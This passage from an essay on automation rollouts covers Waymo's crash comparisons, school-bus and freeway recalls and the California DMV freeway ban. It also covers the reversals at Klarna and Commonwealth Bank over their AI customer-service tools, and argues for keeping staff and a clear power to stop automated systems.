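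Regulators also count how often safety drivers take control during testing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers these counts for the year to November 2025. They are misleading in the same way as override rates, because a company can reduce its number by testing on quiet streets or by telling drivers to wait longer before they step in.

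### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The most prominent evidence on the safety of driverless taxis comes from Waymo, the market leader, which compares its crashes with those of human drivers in five areas, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody at the wheel. It calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

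Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and it publishes the data behind the comparison. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, using mileage the company supplied. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by two technology publications support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

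It is harder to say what the comparison proves about any particular use of the cars:

- It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways.
- It combines all software versions, so good results from older versions could hide a bad update.
- The human average includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.
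- It has no separate result for deaths. To show a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without one.

It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing doesn't affect the figures unless it hits something.

### Repairs that did not last

In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped school buses, one of them while a student was still in the road. Waymo updated its software and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, though recalls like this are usually carried out through a software update. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who claimed that the updates had improved performance to "a level better than human drivers".

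A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations, like complaints, depend on somebody seeing the violation and reporting it.

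Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, at first only those who had signed up to try new features, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported. In May 2026 it paused freeway service because cars were driving into closed construction zones. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

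After the service resumed, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its freeway service in other states too. It filed two more recalls on 19 November and was still working on the repair for the closed-lane problem the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

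Both cases suggest that a provider should treat a repair like a new launch, with its own silent running and its own audit. With only thirteen known incidents, a provider cannot quickly show that a repair has worked. If incidents had been happening about six times a month, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of two weeks without one even if the repair had done nothing. If they had been happening twice a month, the provider would need about six weeks without an incident to reach the same confidence.

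The DMV's order also shows that a regulator can lower automation without ending it. Waymo still runs taxis on surface streets, where its record is strongest, and is allowed to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Regulators were relaxing other limits in the same year. In August the CPUC approved a plan that lets Waymo carry passengers in 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026).

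### The people behind a driverless car

Waymo's cars have no driver, but they can send remote staff a request for help in unusual situations, such as a blocked road. The staff supply information, and the software continues to drive. This resembles a referral in the benefit office, except that the car may be stopped in traffic until the staff respond.

The CPUC requires driverless pilot programs to keep a link open between passengers and remote operators throughout the ride, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. California's 2026 rules add training requirements for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

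A driverless service can run short of remote staff. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo later said the cars had sent remote staff a surge of confirmation requests, which caused delays. Staffing that suits an ordinary day may be far too low when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, so providers should plan for surges as well as average demand.

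### Klarna's return to hiring

The Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant for customer support in early 2024. A month later, the company announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 per cent, and that the assistant would add US$40 million to that year's profit.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started hiring people for customer support again. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* adds that the chatbot handled routine questions well but struggled with those that needed judgement or empathy. Klarna did not publish figures for the drop in quality, so it is unclear which measure revealed the problem, or whether the fall in repeat enquiries was partly due to customers giving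 up.

The reversal was also much smaller than many headlines implied. The pilot had only two agents at the time, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the interview. Klarna kept the assistant but wanted customers to be able to reach a person if they asked. By November 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

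Klarna's workforce has continued to shrink, from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. In November 2026 the company announced another assistant, for shopping, returns and bookings. Its *From returns to restaurant bookings* describes a release to a small group of users, with a waiting list for everyone else. That is a more cautious start, though the announcement gives no conditions for widening access.

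### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In the summer of 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was answering calls. According to the Finance Sector Union, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

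The bank withdrew the cuts in August and called them an error. Call volumes had not fallen as expected, according to IBTimes Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026). Even the bank's own figure, a saving of 2,000 calls a week, seems too small to justify the cuts. If each call took a quarter of an hour, that would save 500 hours a week, or the work of about 13 full-time staff. The bot may have saved work in other ways, but the bank could have found out by waiting a few months before cutting any jobs.

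Automation continued after this reversal too. By May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a member of staff, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. It isn't clear how many of those conversations left the customer satisfied. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that a contractor in Johannesburg had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat.

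The bank's other job cuts are weaker evidence about automation. Bloomberg's *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports that it planned to cut about 120 jobs in April 2026, but that the union described only six of them as "impacted by automation". The bank denies that its cuts to technology jobs are a direct result of AI.

### Why it is hard to go back

Commonwealth Bank could easily reverse its decision because the 45 people had not yet left. Reversing such a decision takes much longer once staff have gone. If the benefit office had to withdraw its software while it was running at full scope, officers would need 120 hours a week to decide the 180 claims the software had been awarding. That is the full working time of the four officers the office no longer employs. The remaining four have ten spare hours a week between them, enough to decide 15 of the claims. If hiring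 and training replacements took 16 weeks, 2,640 claims would pile up.

A company can also lose the ability to return work to human staff without anyone deciding to give it up. Siemiatkowski puts natural attrition at Klarna at about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, a company that stops hiring keeps about half of its original staff after three years. Those who stay may also lose practice, although the evidence on this is mixed.

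Moving staff to other work is safer than letting them go, because the employer could ask some of them to return to their old jobs in an emergency. Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, retrained many customer service workers as interior design advisers when its chatbot took over about 47 per cent of enquiries, according to IBTimes UK. The benefit office could also reassign its four surplus officers. If it recalled all four, it would have enough staff to return to any earlier stage immediately.

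Money can also make it harder to reduce automation. If the office has already removed four salaries from next year's budget, its manager has to ask for them back and admit that the project has failed. The office can avoid this by counting the savings only after a year at full scope. A contract can have a similar effect. If an office has agreed to pay for 180 automated awards a week for three years, making fewer will not lower its fees. It should therefore negotiate the right to reduce the number, or to end the contract, before signing.

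Often nobody has the job of stopping the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept using averages for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member ruled that they did not prove a debt. Waymo, by contrast, lost access to California's freeways six days after its cars entered the construction zone, because an outside agency had the power to act. Few services have a regulator that can act as fast, so the provider needs to give the power to stop the system to somebody whose budget doesn't depend on the savings from automation.

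The office can test whether it could return to manual awards by switching the software off for one day each quarter. On an average day, the four officers would have to make 36 awards by hand. This would take 24 hours of staff time, all they have in a working day, so appeals and other claims would have to wait until the next morning.
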